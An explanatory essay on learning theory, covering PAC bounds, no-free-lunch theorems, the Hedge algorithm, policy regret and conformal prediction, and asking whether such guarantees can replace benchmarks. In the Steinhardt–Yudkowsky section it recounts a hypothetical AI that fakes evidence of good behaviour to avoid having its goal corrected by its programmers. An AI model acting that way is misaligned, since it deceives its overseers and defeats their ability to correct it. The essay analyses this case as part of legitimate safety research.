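# Can theoretical guarantees for learning methods replace empirical benchmarks?

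## What a guarantee claims and what a benchmark shows

Machine learning builds predictors from examples instead of hand-written rules. Researchers have two kinds of evidence about whether a learning method works. They can prove a theorem that the method has some property on every dataset that meets stated conditions, and they can compare it with rival methods on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of data with a scoring rule. The theoretical tradition goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971 and by Leslie Valiant in 1984. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces modern benchmarking to the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. DARPA settled on shared public datasets, with scoring on data that the competitors had not seen.

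Benchmarks now dominate the field, but theorems are attractive because they cover data that nobody has collected yet. Whether they can replace benchmarks depends on what each kind of evidence establishes, which requires some terms to explain.

### Methods, models and risk

A learning method, also called a learning algorithm, is a procedure that takes a dataset and returns a fitted model, which is a single predictor. The same method run on two datasets will usually return two different fitted models. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) uses the example of sorting animal pictures into cats and non-cats. The dataset is a set of correctly labelled pictures. The method might be to try every rule on a list and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes, and that rule is the fitted model.

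Theorists assume that the labelled pictures come from a fixed but unknown probability distribution over pairs of picture and label, called the data distribution. If each example is a separate draw from this distribution, the examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Ten consecutive frames from a video of the same cat are not independent, and summer and winter photographs may come from different distributions.

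A loss is a number for how wrong one prediction is. In classification the usual choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For a model $f$ and a loss $\ell$, two averages matter:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad R(f)=\mathbb E\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

The left-hand quantity is the empirical error, the average loss on the $n$ examples in hand, which anyone with the data can compute. The right-hand quantity is the risk, the average loss over the whole data distribution. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the probability of getting a new example wrong. A user of the model wants to know the risk, but computing it requires knowing the distribution.

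### Two forms of claim

A guarantee is a theorem that a method has some property whenever stated assumptions hold. Most of those in learning theory have this shape:

> For every distribution in class C, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the property holds.

A benchmark result has this one:

> On this dataset, this fitted model scored 86%.

The best-known guarantee of the first shape is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Sutherland (2025) defines in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*. A method learns a class $H$ of candidate rules if, for every tolerance ε and every failure probability δ, there is a number of examples $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ that is enough whatever the distribution. With at least that many i.i.d. examples, the chance that the fitted model's risk exceeds the best risk available in $H$ by more than ε is below δ. The definition allows for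 failure because any random sample can be unrepresentative. Since $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ does not depend on the distribution, a user who knows $H$ and can count the examples can apply the theorem without knowing anything else about the problem.

Freiesleben and Zezulka break a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split into a training and an evaluation portion, a metric, and a public ranking. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. The evaluation portion is a held-out test set, examples that play no part in training. The score belongs to one fitted model, whereas the PAC definition concerns a method and every dataset it might receive. (Judging a method from scores is harder than judging a model, for reasons that come up later.)

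Few people care about a benchmark's test examples for their own sake. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* gives the example of a model that answered 430 of 500 questions, a number people quote because they expect it to generalize. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because the choice of questions adds randomness, and NIST's *New Report* on the work notes that two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

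### How a score becomes a claim about new data

The step from the fixed questions to the wider population needs a theorem. The simplest one is easy to derive.

Let $f$ be a model fixed in advance, and let a tester draw $n$ fresh examples i.i.d. from the data distribution. Write $X_i$ for the loss on example $i$. Each $X_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and has expected value $R(f)$. Since the examples are independent and $f$ stays the same throughout, the $X_i$ are independent too. Their average is the test error $\hat R(f)$. So the problem is how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value, which Wassily Hoeffding solved in 1963. For quantities between 0 and 1, the inequality in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* becomes

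$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(f)-R(f)|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The proof shows where independence does its work. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, takes the following route to a whole family of such bounds. Let $\Delta=R(f)-\hat R(f)$ be the gap and $\lambda$ any positive number. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds $k$ times its mean with probability at most $1/k$) gives

$$\Pr(\Delta\ge t)\le e^{-\lambda t}\,\mathbb E[e^{\lambda\Delta}].$$

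Because the losses are independent, the expectation splits into a product of $n$ factors, one per example. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by $e^{\lambda^2/8n^2}$, so the product is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8n}$. Choosing $\lambda=4nt$ minimizes the right-hand side, which becomes $e^{-2nt^2}$. The same argument bounds gaps in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

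Now set $2e^{-2nt^2}$ equal to δ and solve for $t$. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\hat R(f)-R(f)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. For 10,000 unseen examples, dividing this by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0136, so the test error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the risk. For the model with 430 right answers out of 500, the margin is 6.1 points, so its measured accuracy of 86% could reflect a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 92%. The margin shrinks with the square root of $n$, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many examples. The 95% describes the procedure, which would give a test error outside the margin for at most one in twenty of the test sets a tester might have drawn.

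Hoeffding's inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so its bound is much looser than necessary in easy cases. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) contains test bounds that shrink like $1/n$ when the model makes no errors. By direct calculation, a model with risk $r$ gets 10,000 examples right with probability $(1-r)^{10000}$, which drops below 5% once $r$ passes about 0.03%. For the same perfect score, the one-sided Hoeffding bound at 95% confidence is 1.2%, about forty times as large.

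Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for reading a score this way: the evaluation data must be independent of the models, the examples must be i.i.d., and there must be enough of them. The first is the easiest to break. A method that stores its training examples in a lookup table and answers "cat" to everything else has zero error on 10,000 stored examples. Careless use of the formula would certify a risk of at most 1.4%, but the real risk could be 50%. The derivation assumes that $f$ is fixed, and here the examples determined $f$. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) first fixes a classifier, then applies Hoeffding's inequality to data that had no part in choosing it, and only then lets the classifier be the one that training produced. Repeatedly using one test set to pick models breaks the same condition more slowly. Bounds can be computed from the training data,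 but they need an extra term to account for the freedom to choose $f$ using that data.

The most common use of a benchmark, estimating how well a model will perform on new data, already relies on a theoretical guarantee. Without Hoeffding's inequality or a similar result, a score on 10,000 test images describes only how the model performed on those images.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

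The test-set bound applies to a model that is already fitted. There is no unconditional proof that one learning method beats another, and a small example shows why.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, describe bowls of oatmeal by three features: hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not. That makes eight possible bowls, each either tasty (T) or not (N). Suppose a learner has tried five of them (six in the paper's version), and all five were tasty. There are eight possible ways to label the other three. The table shows how many of those three labels each of three methods predicts correctly.

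| True labels of the untried bowls | Method predicting T, T, T | Method predicting N, N, N | Method predicting T, N, T |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, T, T | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| T, T, N | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| T, N, T | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| T, N, N | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| N, T, T | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| N, T, N | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| N, N, T | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| N, N, N | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Averaged over the eight possible labelings of the three untried bowls, the method that expects the pattern to continue does no better than the one that expects it to reverse. The same is true of any other method, because whatever it predicts for an untried bowl, exactly half of the labelings agree with it. It therefore averages 1.5 correct predictions over the three bowls. The five bowls already eaten don't help, because all eight labelings are consistent with them.

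Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved this in general. For any two methods A and B, there are "as many" possible truths for which A makes fewer errors on unseen inputs as there are for which B does. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. This applies even to cross-validation, the standard procedure of holding back part of the data, training several candidate methods on the rest, and choosing the one that does best on the part held back. Averaged over all possible truths, cross-validation does no better than anti-cross-validation, which chooses the candidate that does worst.

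The weak point is the averaging, because counting the eight labelings equally assumes that each untried bowl is a coin flip whatever the others were like, so that nobody could learn about one bowl from the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert needed to justify this assumption and never did. Sutherland argues that the world is not uniformly random and that experience shows some classes of rules tend to work better than others. In a later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert denies ever advocating the uniform distribution. He describes it as a tool for proving results about other distributions, and argues that anyone who prefers cross-validation must supply an assumption about which problems the world presents.

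A weaker theorem holds without averaging. Sutherland's version uses the VC dimension of a class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For any method and any number of training examples up to half the VC dimension, there is a distribution on which some rule in the class is perfect but the method's risk is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This distribution may differ for each method and sample size. No method is therefore reliable on every problem, even among problems that some other method would solve.

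### Guarantees relative to a class of rules

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that learning theory is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because the theorems treat a method as a function of the data alone, while many standard methods also take a class of rules that the user supplies. The class expresses the user's assumptions about the problem. It is fair to expect such a method to do about as well as the class allows.

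Theorists can prove that empirical risk minimization, which keeps the rule with the fewest errors on the training set, has an expected risk within $\sqrt{\ln|H|/(2n)}$ of the best rule in a finite class $H$, for every data distribution. With a million rules and 10,000 i.i.d. examples, that is 2.6 percentage points. The opposite method, which keeps the rule with the most errors, comes just as close to the worst rule in the class. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. In a simplified version that trains a hundred candidates on half of 10,000 examples and chooses among them on the other half, the expected risk is within 2.1 points of the best candidate's. Nobody has a comparable theorem in favour of anti-cross-validation, which chooses the candidate that does worst on the held-out examples.

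None of this contradicts Wolpert. If labels were assigned by coin flips, the guarantee for empirical risk minimization would still hold, but even the best rule in a modest class would be wrong about half the time, so coming close to it would be useless. The guarantee doesn't establish whether the class contains a good rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, and also that the proofs assume i.i.d. sampling, which must be justified in each application. They add that in deep learning it is hard to separate the method from the class of rules, so their reply applies less clearly to neural networks than to older methods.

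Statisticians sometimes object to the word "guarantee" because a guarantee comes from an assumption. Boasting that a rival's method has no guarantee therefore amounts to boasting of an assumption that the rival did not make. This objection is fair, though a little hard on the theorist. The rival method presumably also works under some conditions and fails under others, but nobody has worked out which, and there may be no conditions under which it works.

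Some guarantees are an exception because they assume nothing about how the data arise, not even that the data follow a probability law. For example, certain rules for combining the forecasts of several predictors do nearly as well as the best predictor on any sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent designed to defeat them. These guarantees are still relative to the predictors being combined, so the combined forecasts may be bad if even the best predictor is bad.

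### Three ways to miss practice

A guarantee can be faultless as mathematics and still miss practice, and it can do so in three ways.

The theorem's assumption may be false. Suppose the 10,000 test pictures are 1,000 bursts of ten nearly identical frames. The pictures are then not independent, so the test set holds roughly 1,000 pictures' worth of information, and the correct margin of error is nearer 4.3 percentage points than 1.4. Gorriz makes a similar complaint about cross-validation, where the training sets overlap but researchers still treat the scores as if they came from separate experiments. The test pictures may also come from one hospital's scanner and the patients' pictures from another's. This is distribution shift, a difference between the distribution the guarantee covers and that of the data the model is used on. The model may still do well at the second hospital, since a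 false assumption does not make the conclusion false, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

The bound may be too loose. A worst-case bound has to hold for the least favourable distribution in its class, and few users face that one. A linear classifier on ten features, one of the simplest methods in use, has a VC dimension of 11. Sutherland's general bound requires roughly 127,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a risk within 5 percentage points of the best such classifier. With 130 examples, the same formula allows an excess of 100 points, which makes the bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. Sutherland notes that knowing more about the distribution may lead to better bounds, though this requires another assumption.

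A guarantee may also bound the wrong quantity. Wolpert criticizes much of learning theory for this, because many of its proofs concern the error over all inputs, including those the method has already seen. In the oatmeal example, with all eight bowls equally common, a learner who remembers the five known bowls and guesses the rest has an expected error of 19% overall but 50% on the three it hasn't seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the two measures are often nearly equal in practice, which is true where inputs seldom repeat, as with photographs. A more ordinary problem is that risk is an average, so a medical model with a risk of 2% could be wrong about every patient in a group that makes up 2% of the population.

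## Prediction with expert advice: a guarantee for every sequence of data

The strongest case for theory comes from some rules for combining forecasts, which are guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best forecaster on any sequence of outcomes. In the standard setting, a learner hears predictions from several forecasters each day, follows one of them, and then sees the outcome.

### The game

Researchers call the advisers experts, though an expert may be a person, a statistical model or a fixed rule, and need not know anything. There are $N$ experts and $T$ rounds. Each round goes as follows:

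1. The learner gives each expert a probability and follows one expert drawn at random with those probabilities.
2. An adversary sets a loss between 0 and 1 for every expert.
3. The learner suffers the loss of the expert it followed, and sees the losses of all $N$.

Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives spam filtering as an example of such a game. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter, so next month's spam may not follow the same distribution as last month's.

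No learner can promise a small total loss, because the adversary may give every expert a loss of 1 in every round. The theory instead measures regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. If $p_{t,i}$ is the probability of following expert $i$ in round $t$ and $\ell_{t,i}$ is that expert's loss,

$$\text{Regret}=\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i=1}^N p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_{t,i}.$$

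The inner sum is the learner's expected loss in round $t$, averaged over its own random draw.

The obvious strategy of following whichever expert has the best record so far can fail badly. Suppose the first of two experts loses half a unit in round 1 and the second loses nothing. In every later round, the expert in the lead loses one unit and the other loses nothing. Over 1,000 rounds the strategy loses at least 999 units, while each expert loses about 500. An adversary can do the same to any learner whose choice it can predict, so the learner has to randomize.

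### The Hedge algorithm and its bound

Hedge, also called exponential weights, goes back to work by Vovk in 1990 and by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. Before each round, the learner divides each weight by the total to get the probabilities. After the round, it shrinks each weight according to the loss:

$$p_{t,i}=\frac{w_{t,i}}{\sum_j w_{t,j}},\qquad w_{t+1,i}=w_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}.$$

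The number $\eta$ is the learning rate, which controls how much each mistake reduces an expert's weight. Suppose ten experts each start with a probability of 10% and the learning rate is 0.136. If four of them are wrong in the first round, their weights are multiplied by 0.873. Dividing by the new total then gives each of the four a probability of 9.2% and each of the other six 10.5%. One mistake has little effect, but the reductions compound, so an expert with 20 more mistakes than a rival has about a fifteenth of the rival's probability.

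Koolen, in *Machine Learning Theory. Lecture 7*, proves that Hedge satisfies

$$\text{Regret}\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

whatever the adversary does. The first term is large when the learner is slow to drop bad experts, and the second is large when it overreacts to each round. The sum is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, where the bound becomes

$$\text{Regret}\le\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

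The proof follows a single quantity, the total weight $W_t=\sum_i w_{t,i}$, which theorists call a potential. It starts at $N$. Write $\hat\ell_t$ for the learner's expected loss in round $t$. In that round the total weight changes by the factor

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_i p_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}\le e^{-\eta\hat\ell_t+\eta^2/8}.$$

So whenever the learner suffers, the total weight has to shrink. Let $L$ be the learner's total expected loss and $L^*$ the best expert's total loss. After $T$ rounds the total weight is at most $Ne^{-\eta L+\eta^2T/8}$. It is also at least $e^{-\eta L^*}$, because the best expert's own weight is part of it. Taking logarithms of

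$$e^{-\eta L^*}\le N e^{-\eta L+\eta^2T/8}$$

and rearranging gives the bound.

The inequality for a single round is Hoeffding's lemma, which is also used to prove the test-set bound in the previous section. That proof required independent examples because the randomness came from the draw of the data. In this proof, the only randomness is in the learner's choice of expert, and the learner sets those probabilities itself, so the only requirement on the data is that losses lie between 0 and 1.

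### What the bound is worth

With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 33.9 units of loss. If the best expert is wrong in 400 rounds, the learner's expected number of errors is at most 434. A particular run could have more errors than expected. If the adversary fixed the losses in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% chance that the learner makes no more than 39 errors above the expected number.

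The number of rounds Hedge needs to guarantee a given average regret grows only logarithmically with the number of experts. To guarantee an average regret below 0.05 per round, it needs 461 rounds with ten experts and 4,145 with a billion.

No other algorithm can do much better than Hedge in the worst case. Seldin's textbook shows this with an adversary who sets every loss by a fair coin flip. Any learner's expected loss is $T/2$, but the luckiest expert loses less. As the numbers of experts and rounds grow, the difference approaches $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, which is exactly Hedge's bound. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the luckiest expert makes about 476 errors on average, compared with the learner's 500. This regret of 24 arises only because the best expert is chosen in hindsight, since no one can predict the coin flips.

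A theorem completely replaces benchmarks for establishing that Hedge's expected regret stays below 34. It holds for all $2^{1000}$ possible sequences of a thousand yes-or-no outcomes, of which a benchmark would test only a handful. An expected regret above 34 on any sequence would mean a bug in the code.

The guarantee is narrow, though, because it only limits how much worse the learner does than the best expert. If the best of the ten experts is wrong half the time, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 53.4%. Flipping a coin has an expected error rate of 50%, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem. Including every possible expert doesn't help. For yes-or-no outcomes, that requires one expert for each of the $2^T$ possible sequences of predictions. One of them must be perfect, but the theorem then guarantees only that average regret is at most 59%, however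 long the game lasts.

The bound is also a poor guide to setting the algorithm's learning rate. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) tests exponential weights on French electricity demand, with 24 forecasting models as the experts and forecasts due at noon for the next 24 hours. The learning rate that minimizes the bound was around one millionth. At that rate the weights barely moved, and the typical error was 0.724 gigawatts, the same as for a plain average of the available forecasts. A variant designed to do nearly as well as the best fixed mixture of experts, instead of the best single expert, reduced the error to about 0.63 gigawatts with learning rates thousands of times larger.

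The theoretical rate was probably so low because the formula has to allow for the largest possible loss in a round. With demand of up to 93 gigawatts, the squared error could reach about 8,600, but it averaged around 0.5. The researchers got better results by using, at each step, whichever learning rate had the best record so far. On a second dataset, from Slovakia, this did as well for the mixture variant as the best fixed rate chosen in hindsight, though the researchers could not prove a guarantee for the method. A user who chose the theoretical rate would have had the theorem's guarantee but done no better than by averaging.

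### Steinhardt and Yudkowsky on guarantees without assumptions

In his 2014 essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, posted on the forum LessWrong, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used these results in a dispute about the foundations of statistics. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before seeing the data, and revise it as data arrive. Frequentists use no prior and judge a procedure by how well it performs across the situations it might meet. The essay uses "frequentist" loosely for everything that is not Bayesian.

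One criticism Steinhardt wanted to answer was that frequentist methods must assume a correct model or i.i.d. data. His example is a bettor who knows nothing about horses but sees other people's bets before each race. After a fairly small number of races, the bettor can be sure of doing almost as well as the best of these people, even if there are a billion of them and their bets are correlated in complicated ways. Steinhardt thinks statistics should let the user list everything that might be reasonable, then do nearly as well as the best item on the list. The user explicitly assumes that something on the list has a low error. A Bayesian's guarantee, Steinhardt says, assumes that the data came from the prior, which is rarely true.

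Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, replied in the comments that Bayesianism is a background theory of what makes reasoning correct, and that people who hold it can use any algorithm that works. When a frequentist algorithm works, he argued, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. He said he had first complained about frequentist guarantees when discussing a self-improving AI that maximizes smiles. For as long as anyone has observed this AI, it has produced smiles by making people happy. Once it is clever enough to see that its programmers would correct its goal, it fakes the evidence, and when it has the technology, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky doubted that Steinhardt's favourite algorithm could handle this case. His own rough idea was a Bayesian AI that is uncertain about what its programmers want and asks them when the uncertainty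 matters.

Steinhardt called this a bad test, because nobody can tell whether any method passes it without relying on vague arguments. He also thought that any agent able to function near a human level would be robust to changes of context, though another commenter pointed out that such changes often trip up humans. He then took the test as Yudkowsky had posed it and proposed online learning with an extra action called "query programmer". Asking would carry a small fixed penalty, such as 0.001, low enough that the AI asks whenever it is seriously unsure and high enough that it eventually acts alone. He admitted that someone would still have to bound the regret of the other actions, but thought that Yudkowsky's proposal was just as incomplete.

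Steinhardt added that no one can do well with literally no assumptions, since moving a speck of dust might blow up the universe. A prior gives that possibility a low probability without removing it, and in his view this hides the question of which assumptions a person should be willing to make.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. To change his mind, someone would have to refute the standard arguments for Bayesian reasoning and produce an alternative that withstands the same scrutiny. One of those arguments, the Dutch book argument, is that a person whose betting odds break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Yudkowsky concluded that a method open to such bets must give some wrong answers, even with unlimited computing power and a well-calibrated prior. Steinhardt had compared this objection to stopping a trader whose program is about to make thousands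 of dollars in order to check that no subset of the trades loses money.

Steinhardt and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions. Steinhardt wanted methods with guarantees that users can rely on today, while Yudkowsky wanted to know what justifies any method at all. Steinhardt is right on the narrow point, since the horse-betting guarantee doesn't require i.i.d. data or a true model. When another commenter objected that the bound is vacuous if the list includes every possible model, Steinhardt agreed that progress requires structural assumptions. He valued the bound because it holds even when the data are correlated or adversarial.

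But the bound doesn't cover Yudkowsky's case either, for reasons unrelated to i.i.d. data. Hedge must receive the true losses after each round, and the AI in the story fakes them. The bound also requires a cap on the loss in any one round. An extra loss of 34 units over 1,000 rounds is modest when a unit is a lost bet, but not when it is a catastrophe.

### When the learner's actions change what comes next

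A more ordinary difficulty arises when outcomes depend on the learner's earlier actions. In Seldin's example, a learner predicts congestion on a network link, and the prediction becomes wrong if the operator reroutes traffic because of it. Hedge's bound still holds for the losses that actually occur, but it becomes hard to interpret.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) explain the problem in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Regret compares the learner's loss with what a fixed action would have lost against the same sequence of losses. But if the adversary was reacting to the learner, sticking to that action would have led to a different sequence. Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, the adversary gives every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner who repeats that action forever has almost no regret, because every alternative has the same loss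 in each round after the first.

They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had played a fixed action from the start. No learner can keep policy regret small against every adversary. Suppose the learner takes action $a$ in round 1 with probability $p > 0$. The adversary gives every action a loss of 0 in that round, then a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner started with $a$ and 0 if it didn't. The learner's expected loss over $T$ rounds is about $pT$, while always playing any other action would have given a loss of 0. The ordinary regret is zero, since all actions have the same loss in each round.

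A guarantee is possible again if the adversary can remember only the last $m$ rounds. The learner repeats each action for a block of rounds longer than $m$, so that for most of the block the adversary is responding to that action alone. It then treats the average loss over the block as a single observation. This turns an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows like $\sqrt T$ into one whose policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. For 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the ordinary regret would be about 32 and the policy regret 100.

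Later work has kept this distinction. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) contrasts weather forecasting, where forecasts don't affect the outcomes and ordinary regret makes sense, with a stock market where competitors respond. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses policy regret for opponents who adapt to the learner's recent strategies, again with limited memory. So the guarantee for reactive environments does require an assumption about the world, that its responses depend only on the learner's recent behavior.

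Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees work by trying everything, which is acceptable only if every mistake is recoverable. When harm is irreparable, total regret matters rather than average regret. With ten experts, going from 1,000 rounds to 10,000 lowers Hedge's bound on average regret from 3.4% to 1.1% but raises its bound on total regret from 34 to 107.

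Their learner can ask a mentor what to do, much like Steinhardt's extra action. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Their first theorem shows that, in general, a learner that asks in a shrinking fraction of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

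The positive result assumes that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of rules that is learnable in the ordinary, catastrophe-free setting, and that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Then both the fraction of rounds spent asking and the total regret go to zero as the number of rounds grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to learners that pursue rewards in an environment their actions can permanently change, and there the average regret and the rate of asking both go to zero.

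Both results depend heavily on the similarity assumption. The assumption is plausible for a robot car that meets a slightly different junction. It is harder to defend for Yudkowsky's AI, which behaves well in every situation its programmers have seen and badly in a new one that may look much the same to them.

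## Conformal prediction: exact coverage while the data stay exchangeable

Unlike Hedge, whose guarantee is relative to the best expert, conformal prediction gives an absolute guarantee. It turns a model's single prediction into a set of possible answers, such as "between 4 and 10 days". The user chooses the probability that the set contains the true answer, for example 90%. Vladimir Vovk, one of the originators of Hedge, pioneered the method with colleagues in the 1990s. It works with any model and needs one assumption about the data.

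### Exchangeability

Examples are exchangeable if their order carries no information. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define this as the requirement that for every reordering σ of the examples $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$,

$$(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)\overset{d}{=}(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n)}),$$

where the symbol means that both sides have the same probability distribution.

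I.i.d. examples are always exchangeable, but exchangeable examples need not be independent. In a shuffled deck, the tenth card is as likely to be an ace as the first, but an ace in first place makes one in second place less likely. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A tutorial on conformal prediction*, point out that averaging several i.i.d. distributions usually gives a distribution that is exchangeable but not i.i.d. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, then tosses it repeatedly. Any two orderings of the same heads and tails are equally likely, but the tosses aren't independent, because a few heads in a row suggest that the coin is the one that favors heads, which makes another head more likely.

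A series with a trend is not exchangeable. If prices rise every month, the latest price is the highest, and shuffling the months would destroy that pattern.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Split conformal prediction is the simplest version of the method. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days each new patient will stay, with 90% coverage.

1. The hospital fits a model to some of its past records, using any learning method.
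2. It takes 99 other past patients, the calibration examples, and scores each by how far the model's prediction was from the true length of stay.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose this is 3 days.
4. For a new patient, it outputs every length of stay within 3 days of the prediction. If the model predicts 7 days, the set is 4 to 10 days.

With $n$ calibration examples and a tolerated miss rate α, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 examples and α = 0.1, $k$ is 90. With fewer than nine examples at the same α, $k$ is larger than $n$, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer.

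The method works with other scores too. For a multiple-choice question, a common score is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%.

### Why any model gets its 90%

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proves the guarantee in a few lines. The proof adds the new patient's score, which is still unknown, to the 99 calibration scores. The model was trained on other records, so it is a fixed rule for these 100 patients. If the patients are exchangeable, their scores are too, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, leaving ties aside.

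The set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score ranks 90th or lower among all 100, which has a probability of 90/100. In general, without ties,

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;\Pr\big(Y\in C(X)\big)=\frac{k}{n+1}\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac1{n+1},$$

where $C(X)$ is the set for a new example with features $X$ and true answer $Y$. Ties can only raise the coverage.

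The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy. A model that predicts 7 days for everyone gets the same coverage as an excellent one, but with wider intervals. The guarantee is also far tighter than the worst-case bounds in the earlier sections, because with 99 calibration examples coverage can exceed the target by at most one percentage point.

The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration patients, but a hospital usually calibrates once. For i.i.d. data without ties, the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets is known. With 99 calibration patients, the coverage for all later patients falls between about 83% and 95% for nineteen out of twenty calibration sets. With 999, it falls between about 88% and 92%. A hospital that will use one threshold for thousands of patients should therefore calibrate on more than 99.

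### Useless sets can have perfect coverage

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that ignores the data. It outputs the set of all possible answers with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise, so it has exactly 90% coverage but is useless for prediction.

A real application therefore also needs small sets, and their size depends on the model and the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method. If the score is the plain prediction error, every patient's interval has the same width, even if hospital stays after heart surgery vary much more than stays after childbirth. Dividing each error by an estimate of the typical error for that kind of patient gives wide intervals only where they are needed. Both scores give 90% coverage, so the coverage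 theorem can't be used to choose between them.

Some theorems show that split conformal intervals are nearly as narrow as the best possible ones if the errors follow the same symmetric distribution for every patient and the fitted model comes close to the true average for each kind of patient. These conditions are much stronger than exchangeability. Few users can be sure that either holds, so they compare the average size of the prediction sets on held-out data. The coverage theorem therefore replaces a benchmark for coverage, but users still need a benchmark to choose the model and score.

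### Coverage for whom?

Like risk, coverage is an average over cases. If 95% of the sets are right for nine tenths of patients and only 45% for the remaining tenth, overall coverage is still 90%. Statisticians call this average marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the stronger property that

$$\Pr\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

for almost every value $x$ of the features, so that each patient gets the stated probability whatever their age and history.

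No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that any method with this guarantee produces intervals of infinite expected length at almost every $x$, except at values that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. If the features include continuous measurements, no earlier patient matches the new one exactly, and without further assumptions, patients with exactly these measurements could respond unlike everyone else. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at a given $x$.

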